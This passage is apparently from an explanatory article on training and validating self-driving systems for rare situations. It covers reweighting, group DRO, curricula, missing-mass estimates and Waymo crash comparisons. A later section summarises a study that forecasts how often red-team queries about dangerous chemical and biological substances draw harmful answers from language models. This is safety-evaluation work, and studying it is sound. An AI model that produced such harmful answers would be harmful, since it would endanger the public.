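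The engineers could also make bicycle cases 1 percent of the training data by keeping all 100 of them and only 9,900 ordinary records, but they would discard 99 percent of their ordinary records. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that repeating rare examples can make a model fit details peculiar to those examples, and that discarding common ones can lose a lot of information.

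### False alarms and distorted probabilities

Giving a rare case more weight usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a missed person counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, then for the 3 images of a person lying in the road and the 300 similar images of tarpaulins, shadows and boxes, the total penalty is 3,000 for never braking and 300 for always braking. A model that cannot tell the images apart will now brake for all 303. That may be the right choice if the harms differ that much, but the model is no better at recognising a person.

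Giving rare cases more weight also changes the model's probabilities. If a certain blurred shape is a person in 1 case out of 100, a well-trained model would give that a probability of 0.01. If the engineers repeat every image of a person 100 times, the training data contain 100 people for every 99 other things with that shape, and the model learns a probability of about 0.5. Any part of the car that uses this number as the real probability will overestimate the chance of a person about fifty-fold, unless someone converts it back.

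Bai and colleagues study models that predict whether a dangerous event is about to happen, using data with more than 10,000 safe examples for every dangerous one. The braking records have about the same imbalance. They report that reweighting and similar methods often produce many false alarms with such data, so they try to reduce the imbalance in stages. One model discards the obviously safe examples. A second model learns from the rest, with one branch trained on a balanced mix of the two classes and another on their natural proportions. Finally, the researchers adjust the second model's last layers on runs that ended in a dangerous event. They found that this gave fewer misses and fewer false alarms than standard methods, but they tested it only on two simulated toy tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk.

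### Hard examples and wrong labels

Engineers have to identify the bicycle records before they can weight or repeat them. Some loss functions avoid this by giving more weight to examples on which the model currently performs poorly. The focal loss, which Bai and colleagues use in one branch of their model, multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer and engineers choose $\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, an example at $p=0.99$ gets a multiplier of 0.0001 and one at $p=0.5$ gets 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large. If the model performs poorly on bicycles on unlit roads, those records gain influence in training even if nobody has labelled them as a group.

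Wrongly labelled records also look hard to the model. Suppose 0.1 percent of the ordinary braking records, about 1,000, have the wrong label. A model that has learned ordinary traffic well will assign these labels a low probability, so the records will get some of the largest multipliers. They also outnumber the bicycle cases ten to one.

Fixed weights also amplify label errors. A single bicycle recording wrongly labeled "do not brake" and given a weight of 1,000 counts as much in training as 1,000 ordinary records. Label errors are easier to prevent, because a person can check 100 labels by hand in an afternoon.

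### Why weights can fade in deep networks

A large network may learn nearly the same boundary between classes however its training examples are weighted. Once it classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, which it does by scaling up its parameters. For simple linear models, theorists have proved that the boundary then approaches the one with the widest margin on both sides. The position of that boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, so giving an example more weight or repeating it does not move the boundary.

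Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained a network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. It also disappeared when the researchers gave 5 percent of the training pictures the wrong label.

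Most engineers stop training long before that. Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, and under the more extreme weights it took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Such a model is usually trained for 3 or 4 passes. Weights can therefore still matter in practice, but their effect depends on when training stops.

A penalty on large parameter values restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Both are forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Byrd and Lipton find it awkward that the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty determines how much the weights count. An engineer who sets a weight of 1,000 because missing a person is 1,000 times worse cannot assume that the finished network reflects that ratio.

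Removing examples had a more lasting effect. When the researchers removed some pictures of one class, the network assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. They suggest discarding common examples as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained theoretically why the weights' effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), theory suggests that weights can still affect performance on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps, partly by changing the margin.

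In a large braking network that already fits all 100 bicycle recordings, a weight of 1,000 multiplies a loss close to zero.

### Training for the worst group

Another approach is to minimise the error of whichever group the model handles worst. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, training searches for the model that makes

$$\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\text{loss}(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

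as small as possible. The half-trained braking model has an error of 0.5 on bicycle cases and 0.01 on ordinary traffic. Group DRO counts only the 0.5, so the model can't improve its score by getting better at ordinary traffic. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and uses it in the next training step.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three data sets where a misleading cue usually gives the right answer. For the first, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The second was about hair colour, and 1,387 of its 162,770 celebrity photographs showed blond men. The third was about whether one sentence follows from or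 contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

With ordinary training, the bird model classified 97.3 percent of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. For the celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 percent. Group DRO with otherwise standard settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent on birds, but did not change it on celebrities and barely changed it on sentences. The networks already fitted nearly every training example in every group, so there was little training error left for group DRO to reduce.

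Group DRO worked much better when a strong penalty on large parameter values kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group in the celebrity dataset rose to 86.7 percent. Without group DRO, the same penalty lowered accuracy on the worst group in the bird dataset from 60.0 to 21.3 percent, because a model that cannot fit every example lowers its average error by fitting the common groups instead of the rare one.

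Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting, their term for drawing training examples equally from every group. They chose the best settings for each method, and the table shows the percentage of test examples each method got right.

| Data set and measure | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Birds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
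| Celebrities, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Celebrities, average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Sentences, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| Sentences, average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but failed on the sentence task, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group and worsened performance on the others. Both methods lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points.

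Such a large gain from 56 images of a rare group is encouraging. But the training set also contained many waterbirds over water and many landbirds on land, so the model mainly had to stop relying on the background. The method might therefore help with a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, but probably less with a person lying in the road.

Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. In the braking example, this adds $C/10$ for the 100 bicycle cases and about $C/1000$ for ordinary traffic, which pushes the model to fit the bicycle cases more closely. On birds, the adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

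Group DRO requires a group label on every training record, but not on the inputs the finished system receives. Sagawa and colleagues knew in advance which cue was misleading, and the makers of the pneumothorax detector would likewise have needed to know about chest drains. Further experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the groups do not have to be exactly right, but somebody must still have a rough idea of what to look for. The model may also do worst on a group because that group's labels are unreliable, in which case training keeps concentrating on errors that it should not correct.

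### Finding difficult cases in the logs

A fleet usually records far more than anyone labels. Suppose the makers of the braking system have another 99 million unlabelled decisions. If bicycle cases are equally common among them, there are about 9,900 more. Adding only these cases to the labelled records would raise the share of bicycle cases to about 1 percent, the same as repeating the original 100 cases 100 times, but with many more people, bicycles and roads. This is probably the best remedy for someone who wants to train only on observed data. Finding the cases is the hard part, because current models are poor at retrieving rare objects from a description, as Embacher and colleagues found.

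*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Waymo, which runs a fleet of self-driving taxis, searched for difficult situations instead of named objects. They used simulations that Waymo already runs, in which experimental driving programs control the car in recorded situations. They trained a model to predict from the recording alone whether such a program would cause a collision or a near miss. Because the model learned from several programs in different regions, it could estimate how difficult a situation was in general.

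They then scored over 14,000 hours of driving, split into more than 5 million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was easy, and in a random sample, the car was the only moving road user in about half of the segments. The researchers sorted the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained a new driving program to imitate the recorded driving, using different selections of segments.

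The program had a collision in 1.46 percent of simulated test segments after training on all the data. Training on a random tenth of the data gave almost the same rate, 1.50 percent, so adding more data with the same mix of easy and hard cases had stopped helping. The rate was 4.15 percent after training on the easiest tenth and 1.23 percent after training on the hardest tenth.

But the program trained only on the hardest tenth covered less distance along its route and was more likely to leave the road or the route in easy segments, which had become too rare in its training. The best overall result came from a curriculum that began with all ten groups in equal proportion and gradually shifted towards the difficult ones. With this curriculum, the program collided in 1.25 percent of segments and had the lowest total rate of collisions, wrong routes and driving off the road, at 2.92 percent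 compared with 3.33 percent for training on everything.

These are research programs, and a collision in 1.25 percent of ten-second segments is about one every 13 minutes. The comparison still matters because every training segment was a real recording, and the researchers used simulation only to choose among them. They also did not have to name the groups in advance. But the score reflects only the dangers that appear in the simulator, so a flooded road with no other traffic could score as easy if the simulator does not model deep water.

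Bronstein and colleagues also suggest using the scores to decide where to send cars to collect data and which logs to keep. That would help with rare cases before training begins.

### Training only on critical moments

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. If the reward depends on a crash, nearly all of the experience has no bearing on it, because even a difficult drive consists mostly of moments when nothing dangerous is happening. Liu and Feng describe this problem as the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments without danger from training.

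In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated at each moment whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as one second. They discarded the moments when no crash was possible and joined the rest together, so that the reward at the end of a run affected only the critical decisions.

In one experiment, a program controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car and received 20 points whenever the car crashed. The dense method discarded 80.5 percent of complete runs and 99.3 percent of all time steps. The ordinary method, which used all the data, made no progress, while the dense method learned to cause crashes, for example by boxing the car in with three vehicles.

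The researchers then trained virtual traffic to test self-driving cars. To estimate a car's crash rate on a simulated two-lane highway to a set precision, they needed about 190 million tests with natural traffic but about 91,000 with the trained traffic. They corrected for the unnaturally high number of dangerous manoeuvres, so the estimate still applied to ordinary driving. On two physical tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles, they needed 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million under natural conditions.

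These results concern the surrounding traffic. Feng and colleagues left training the car under test for later work, which the same group has since reported. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), a news article about the new work, reports a 90 percent improvement in a vehicle's safety performance after training on both crashes and near misses. Near misses are useful partly because they are far more common than crashes, by about a thousand to one in simulation. The article gives no crash counts, so it is hard to know what the 90 percent means in practice. The researchers generated the training situations in simulation, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a notice from one of the project's funders. The result therefore supports concentrating on critical moments, but it doesn't show that recordings alone would have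 been enough.

Deciding which moments are critical is difficult. Liu and Feng point out that a drive that ends in a crash may be uncritical for much of its length, until another road user does something dangerous, and that which moments to select depends on what the model is supposed to learn. If the selection leaves out the moment when the car could first have slowed down, the model can't learn to slow down there.

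### Repairs that disturb other behaviour

In the same news article, Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan work, describes what he calls the seesaw problem. Engineers find a fault and train on variations of the situation to correct it. Later, another side of the same fault, or a new fault, appears. This can happen because the network uses the same parameters for all situations, so a change that helps with bicycles can also alter what the car does at a junction.

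Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, argue that selecting whole dangerous scenarios for further training is too crude, because a scenario can include moments that the original driving program already handles safely and others in which no action would prevent a crash. They want to change the program's behavior only in states where it would eventually crash but a different action could bring the car back to a state it can handle.

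Their method leaves the original program untouched and adds a correction:

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the car and its surroundings, $\pi(s)$ is the original program's action, $\delta(s)$ is the learned correction, and $g(s)$ is a gate that is 1 where the car needs help and can still recover, and 0 where the original program is safe. When the gate is 0, the car takes the original program's action. In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios, the method reduced safety incidents by 48 percent and largely preserved the original driving performance.

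About half of the incidents therefore remained. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe under certain disturbances, but the proof assumes that the gate opens in exactly the right states. In the working system, neural networks estimate which states those are. If their estimates are poor for a rare situation, the gate may stay closed when it should open.

Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses shows that a repair may not work at first. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its taxis had driven past such buses. It had already updated the software that autumn, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. This was a known situation that the cars had met repeatedly and engineers had tried to correct.

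Waymo's school bus violations could have come from a failure to recognise the lights, a faulty rule about when a stopped car may proceed, or a wrong prediction of what the bus would do, so they don't show that Waymo had too few training examples of school buses. Giving recordings of buses more weight would help with some of these causes but not others. Engineers therefore need to find the cause before they choose a remedy, then test the repair on encounters they didn't use to make it.

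## How much stays unseen as more data are collected

Someone who wants to train only on observed data can respond to both weaknesses by proposing to collect more. For a rare case already in the records, the amount of extra data needed is easy to work out, since ten times as much driving yields roughly ten times as many examples of people pushing bicycles across unlit roads. The effect of more driving on situations that have never appeared is harder to know because nobody can count them, but statisticians can estimate how often such situations will come up.

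### The missing mass

Suppose every situation belongs to a type, and each record has probability $p_i$ of being of type $i$. The chance that $n$ independent records contain no example of type $i$ is $(1-p_i)^n$. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared. On average, it equals

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

In 1,000,000 records, a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is almost certain to appear, so it adds almost nothing to this sum. A type with a probability of 1 in 100 million will probably be absent, but it adds only about 0.00000001, so types this rare add much to the sum only if there are very many of them.

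In Feldman's example of a heavy tail, with 50,000 subpopulations, the total probability of the unseen subpopulations is about 37 percent after 5,000 samples, 17 percent after 50,000 and 2.4 percent after 500,000. Collecting more data eventually works well here because the number of subpopulations is finite and the samples come to outnumber them ten to one.

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities, but the Good–Turing estimate doesn't need them. It is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. According to *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021), codebreakers invented it during the Second World War to decipher Enigma. If one record is removed from the data and its type doesn't appear among the rest, that type would have been new to someone who had only the other records. This is true of exactly those records whose type appears once, so the estimate is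 their share of the data.

If 40 types appear exactly once in the 1,000,000 braking records, the estimated chance that a new situation is of a type not in the records is 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004. A fleet that makes 10 million decisions a day would meet about 400 such situations a day. It may still handle some of these correctly.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$. For a million records, that means a typical error of about 0.0008, twenty times the estimate. The braking records are probably far from the worst case, since a count of 40 varies by chance by only six or somewhat more. But a guarantee that holds for any distribution is much looser. One such bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), allows the true missing mass to exceed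 its average by up to 0.0017 at 95 percent confidence. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that without some assumption about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error in the missing mass, however much data there is.

### What counts as a type

The figure of 40 depends on how engineers sort the records. If they treat every camera image as its own type, all 1,000,000 types appear once and the estimate is 1, which would mean that everything the car sees from then on is new. If they use only the types "road clear" and "something ahead", neither appears just once and the estimate is 0. A useful list lies between these extremes. Ideally, it would separate two situations whenever the system could get one right and the other wrong, but nobody has such a list before the failures happen.

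Researchers can also measure how alike situations are, which avoids naming types. In *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022), a new situation counts as seen if it lies within a chosen distance of some record, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes the share of records with no neighbour that close. Someone still has to choose the distance and how to measure it. For example, a photograph of a flooded underpass may differ very little, pixel by pixel, from one of a wet underpass that is safe to drive through.

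Repeated frames also distort the count. If 100 frames show the same flood, the Good–Turing estimate no longer counts it among the types seen once, although the fleet encountered it only once. Engineers should therefore count encounters instead of frames. If the million frames come from 10,000 encounters and 40 types occur in only one encounter each, an estimated 0.4 percent of future encounters will be of a new type. This estimate holds only if driving conditions stay the same, so it does not cover a city that the fleet has yet to enter.

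### A named case with no records

If a single foreseeable case, such as the flooded underpass, makes up a share $p$ of all decisions, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of never seeing it is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If no flooded underpass appears in 1,000,000 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at 95 percent confidence. For a fleet that makes 10 million decisions a day, that is up to 30 a day. The rate could also be zero, and local flood records would probably give a better estimate than driving data. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If they came from only 1,000 drives, it is safer to assume that up to 3 drives in 1,000 could encounter a flood. If all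 the drives took place in a dry summer, the data set no upper limit on the rate in winter.

The same arithmetic applies to fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one per 100 million miles, so an automated car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before release.

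Ten years later, the lower figures are achievable, but only because companies released the cars first. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The Clubic news article *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that this is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

### One surprise per million miles

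Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the best-known argument against relying on more miles of driving. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and engineers test each for a billion miles, fixing whatever they find.

The first car faces 100 types of surprise, and each type comes up once per 100 million miles. During the test, the car meets each type about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all.

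The second car has 100,000 types, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. Any given type has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in the test, so the test finds about 1,000 of them. If the engineers fix every one, 99,000 remain, and a surprise occurs every 1.01 million miles instead of every 1.00 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 69 billion miles would take nearly 350 years.

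A bigger fleet would encounter each type sooner, but the number of types would stay the same. A type can be recorded only after a car has encountered it unexpectedly at least once, so learning all of them from the road means 100 unsafe surprises for the first car and 100,000 for the second. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this approach "drive/fail/fix". It recommends using observed road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and building cars that detect when something unexpected happens.

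Real surprises will vary in rarity. Suppose half come from types as rare as the first car's and half from types as rare as the second's. A billion miles of testing then lowers the rate from one surprise per million miles to about one per two million. Further testing lowers it very little for a long time, so early progress is poor evidence that progress will continue.

The example also assumes that each fix repairs exactly one type. Teaching a car to recognise deep water in an underpass might also help with a flooded car park, and the engineers would then do better than Koopman's figures. But a fix can also fail, as Waymo's first update for stopped school buses did, or disturb other behaviour, as in Liu's seesaw problem.

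Engineers could tell the two cars apart long before the billion miles are over. After 100 million miles, both have had about 100 surprises. The first car has encountered about 63 of its 100 types, 37 of them only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 37 percent of its next surprises will be of unseen types. For the second car, nearly all 100 surprises are of different types, so the estimate is close to 100 percent. A company can make this estimate if it classifies its failures carefully enough to tell which ones repeat.

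### What driverless fleets have achieved

A heavy tail of dangerous situations should be visible in the crash records of driverless cars already on the road. The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower.

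Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent, and covers five metropolitan areas. Its published rates imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
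| IIHS | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to the police | 68% | 60 to 76% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the crash counts. They account for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for error in the human rates. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo adjusts only the injury figures for this. The results also vary by city. IIHS found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent above the human rate, but that figure is based on only about 555,000 miles.

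*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with the newest cars with driver assistance, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. The second comparison partly answers critics who object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with automatic emergency braking would compare well with it, as reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

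In the places where Waymo drives, unseen situations can account for at most the 183 injury crashes in these records, or about one per 1.5 million miles, and other drivers caused some of those. About half of the 183 were front-to-rear collisions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on US crash reports from several operators, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. One fleet has therefore done much better than human drivers on city streets despite a heavy tail of unseen situations.

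It is less clear that the growing mileage is the reason. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, which Jang summarises, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles, and the company's figure at 271.3 million miles is 82 percent. So the reduction barely changed while the mileage rose 38-fold. Over that time the benchmarks changed and Waymo expanded into more places, where keeping the same advantage may have required a lot of learning. Even so, these figures don't show a steady gain from each additional mile.

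Bronstein and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since training on ten times as much ordinary driving hardly reduced their program's simulated collisions. But they tested only one research program, and a larger model might have made more use of the extra data.

Fleet statistics also do not test the observed-data-only view directly, because Waymo does not depend on recordings alone. Work by Bronstein and colleagues shows that its researchers also use simulation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants, people who help when a car is unsure. He thinks robotaxis could not work in general use without them, and calls their use an admission that companies cannot catch every rare case in training. That may be too strong, since remote help would make commercial sense even if rare cases were few. Still, the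 crash figures are results for cars and assistants together.

They also compare the cars with people, which is an easier standard than some engineers want. Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk for a lorry was one death in 100 million hours. Showing that the risk is that low would take 300 million hours without a death, by the rule of three, or 4.5 billion miles at 15 miles an hour. Waymo has driven about 6 percent of that distance.

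### Is driving heavy-tailed?

Koopman assumed a heavy tail of surprises for his second car, which doesn't show that real driving has one. His slide on the real world has a question mark in its heading, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In his later essay, he writes that edge cases in driving "are expected to be" heavy-tailed, a judgement from experience that he supports with reasons but no measurement.

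The best of these reasons is that ordinary things appear in so many combinations. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is about to cross, so the car should stop, wait and then go. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole may look nearly the same, but the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give about a billion combinations, far more than any fleet could record several times each. But most combinations call for no special response. The car should brake for a deer whether there is a trailer or a bus behind it. The number of distinct mistakes can therefore stay manageable even when the number of distinct situations is enormous.

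Embacher and colleagues' counts of objects in driving images and Udandarao and colleagues' counts of concepts in web data are both evidence of a heavy tail in what cameras see. Neither shows a heavy tail in unsafe surprises, which also depend on what the system can already do.

Publicly known failures are mostly of familiar kinds, such as those involving stopped school buses. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes another: in May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. Any driver could have named both situations in advance. But repeated failures are more likely to lead to recalls and headlines, whereas one-off surprises may go unnoticed. The familiar failures therefore might not show that the remaining trouble comes from a fairly short list of hard cases, as it does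 for Koopman's first car. Infobae reports Koopman's complaint that aggregate safety figures can understate such edge cases and minor incidents.

Federal crash data are too coarse to show how often driverless cars have unsafe events of a new kind. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 incidents into the government's categories for human crashes, such as rear-end collisions or turns across another car's path. The share of single-vehicle crashes was only about a fifth to a half of the share among human crashes, depending on how one counts. This shows that driverless cars crash differently, but "single vehicle" covers both a common mistake with a kerb and something that had never happened before. The model's categories also matched the official fields in only 74 percent of the cases that Jang could check. To measure how often new kinds of unsafe event occur, companies would have to publish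 how many of theirs were the first of their kind.

For now, it is reasonable to assume that driving has a heavy tail of rare cases. How much more data collection can achieve depends on how heavy that tail is, which the published numbers don't establish.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A driving log often records only whether something went wrong, but developers can run the same query through a language model many times and measure how likely a bad answer is, even if a single run would almost never produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures at a large scale from a much smaller test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

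A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The researchers found that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to fall as a power of $n$, so it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in $n$. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the most dangerous in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in the small test and extrapolated from it.

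In the main experiment, another model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when it used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Some forecasts were far off, however, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false reassurance.

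Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the combined risk from many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer, which resembles a heavy tail. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63 percent.

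The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend six or more orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work that far out but have not shown it. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and users find new purposes for a model, so the worst future query may be of a kind absent from the test. For the braking system, a similar forecast might use the growth of its errors in deeper puddles to predict its error in a flooded underpass, but only if the records contain puddles.

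## What a trained system does in a situation it has never seen

An unseen case does harm only if the system handles it badly. A braking system trained without records of flooded underpasses might still treat the water as an obstacle and stop, in which case the gap in its data would do no harm. Whether it stops depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike its training data. If it responds badly, safety depends on the system detecting that the situation is new and having a sensible fallback.

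### Where statistical guarantees stop

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the decisions in use come from situations that are absent from the records. The model's average error in use is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{seen}}+\varepsilon\,R_{\text{unseen}}.$$

A held-back test set gives a good estimate of $R_{\text{seen}}$, the error in the recorded kinds of situation, but no information about $R_{\text{unseen}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

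This may hardly change the average error. By the rule of three, flooded underpasses probably make up no more than about 3 in every million decisions, so a model that gets all of them wrong has an average error of at most about 0.000103 instead of 0.0001. Someone who wants to train only on observed data can fairly say that the guarantee on the average still holds. But if driving into a flood is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, 3 such errors in a million decisions add 0.003 to the weighted average, 30 times as much as all the other errors together. The average also doesn't measure how often the model fails once a car has reached a flooded underpass.

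Importance weighting can't fill the gap, because there is no record of a flooded underpass to multiply.

Conformal prediction has a similar limit. This method gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, point out that the guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, or at least that the two are interchangeable. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.)

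Gu and Easwaran illustrate the problem with a sine curve. They trained a neural network on 40 points with inputs between 0 and 5 and 10 points with inputs between 10 and 15, then tested it on inputs between 5 and 10. The network fitted the curve well between 0 and 5, less well between 10 and 15, where it had fewer training points, and very badly between 5 and 10, where it had none.

A straight line across the gap illustrates how large such errors can be. The line would run from about −0.96 at 5 to about −0.54 at 10, but the true sine curve rises to 1 at about 7.9. The line would be wrong there by about 1.7, which is large for a curve that only varies between −1 and 1.

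The gap in the sine example had training data on both sides, which shows that a model can fail inside the region its training data enclose if the right answer changes a lot between neighboring training points. A braking system could have records of dry underpasses and of flooded fields and still have no good basis for a decision about a flooded underpass. People often describe the danger as leaving the enclosed region, and Carbone (2022) writes in *When not to use machine learning* that flexible models are very good within and close to that region and often fail badly outside it.

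To check for a mismatch between training and actual use, Carbone suggests mixing examples from both, drawing some at random, and seeing whether a person can tell which set each came from. If it is easy to tell, the model is likely to fail. The check takes little effort, but it needs examples from use, so engineers can't apply it to a flood that no car has yet recorded.

### How common networks extrapolate

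A network still produces an output for inputs that fall between or beyond its training examples, and for some networks researchers can say what form that output will take. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input unchanged. Such a network can only represent functions made of flat pieces joined together, like a curve drawn with short straight lines.

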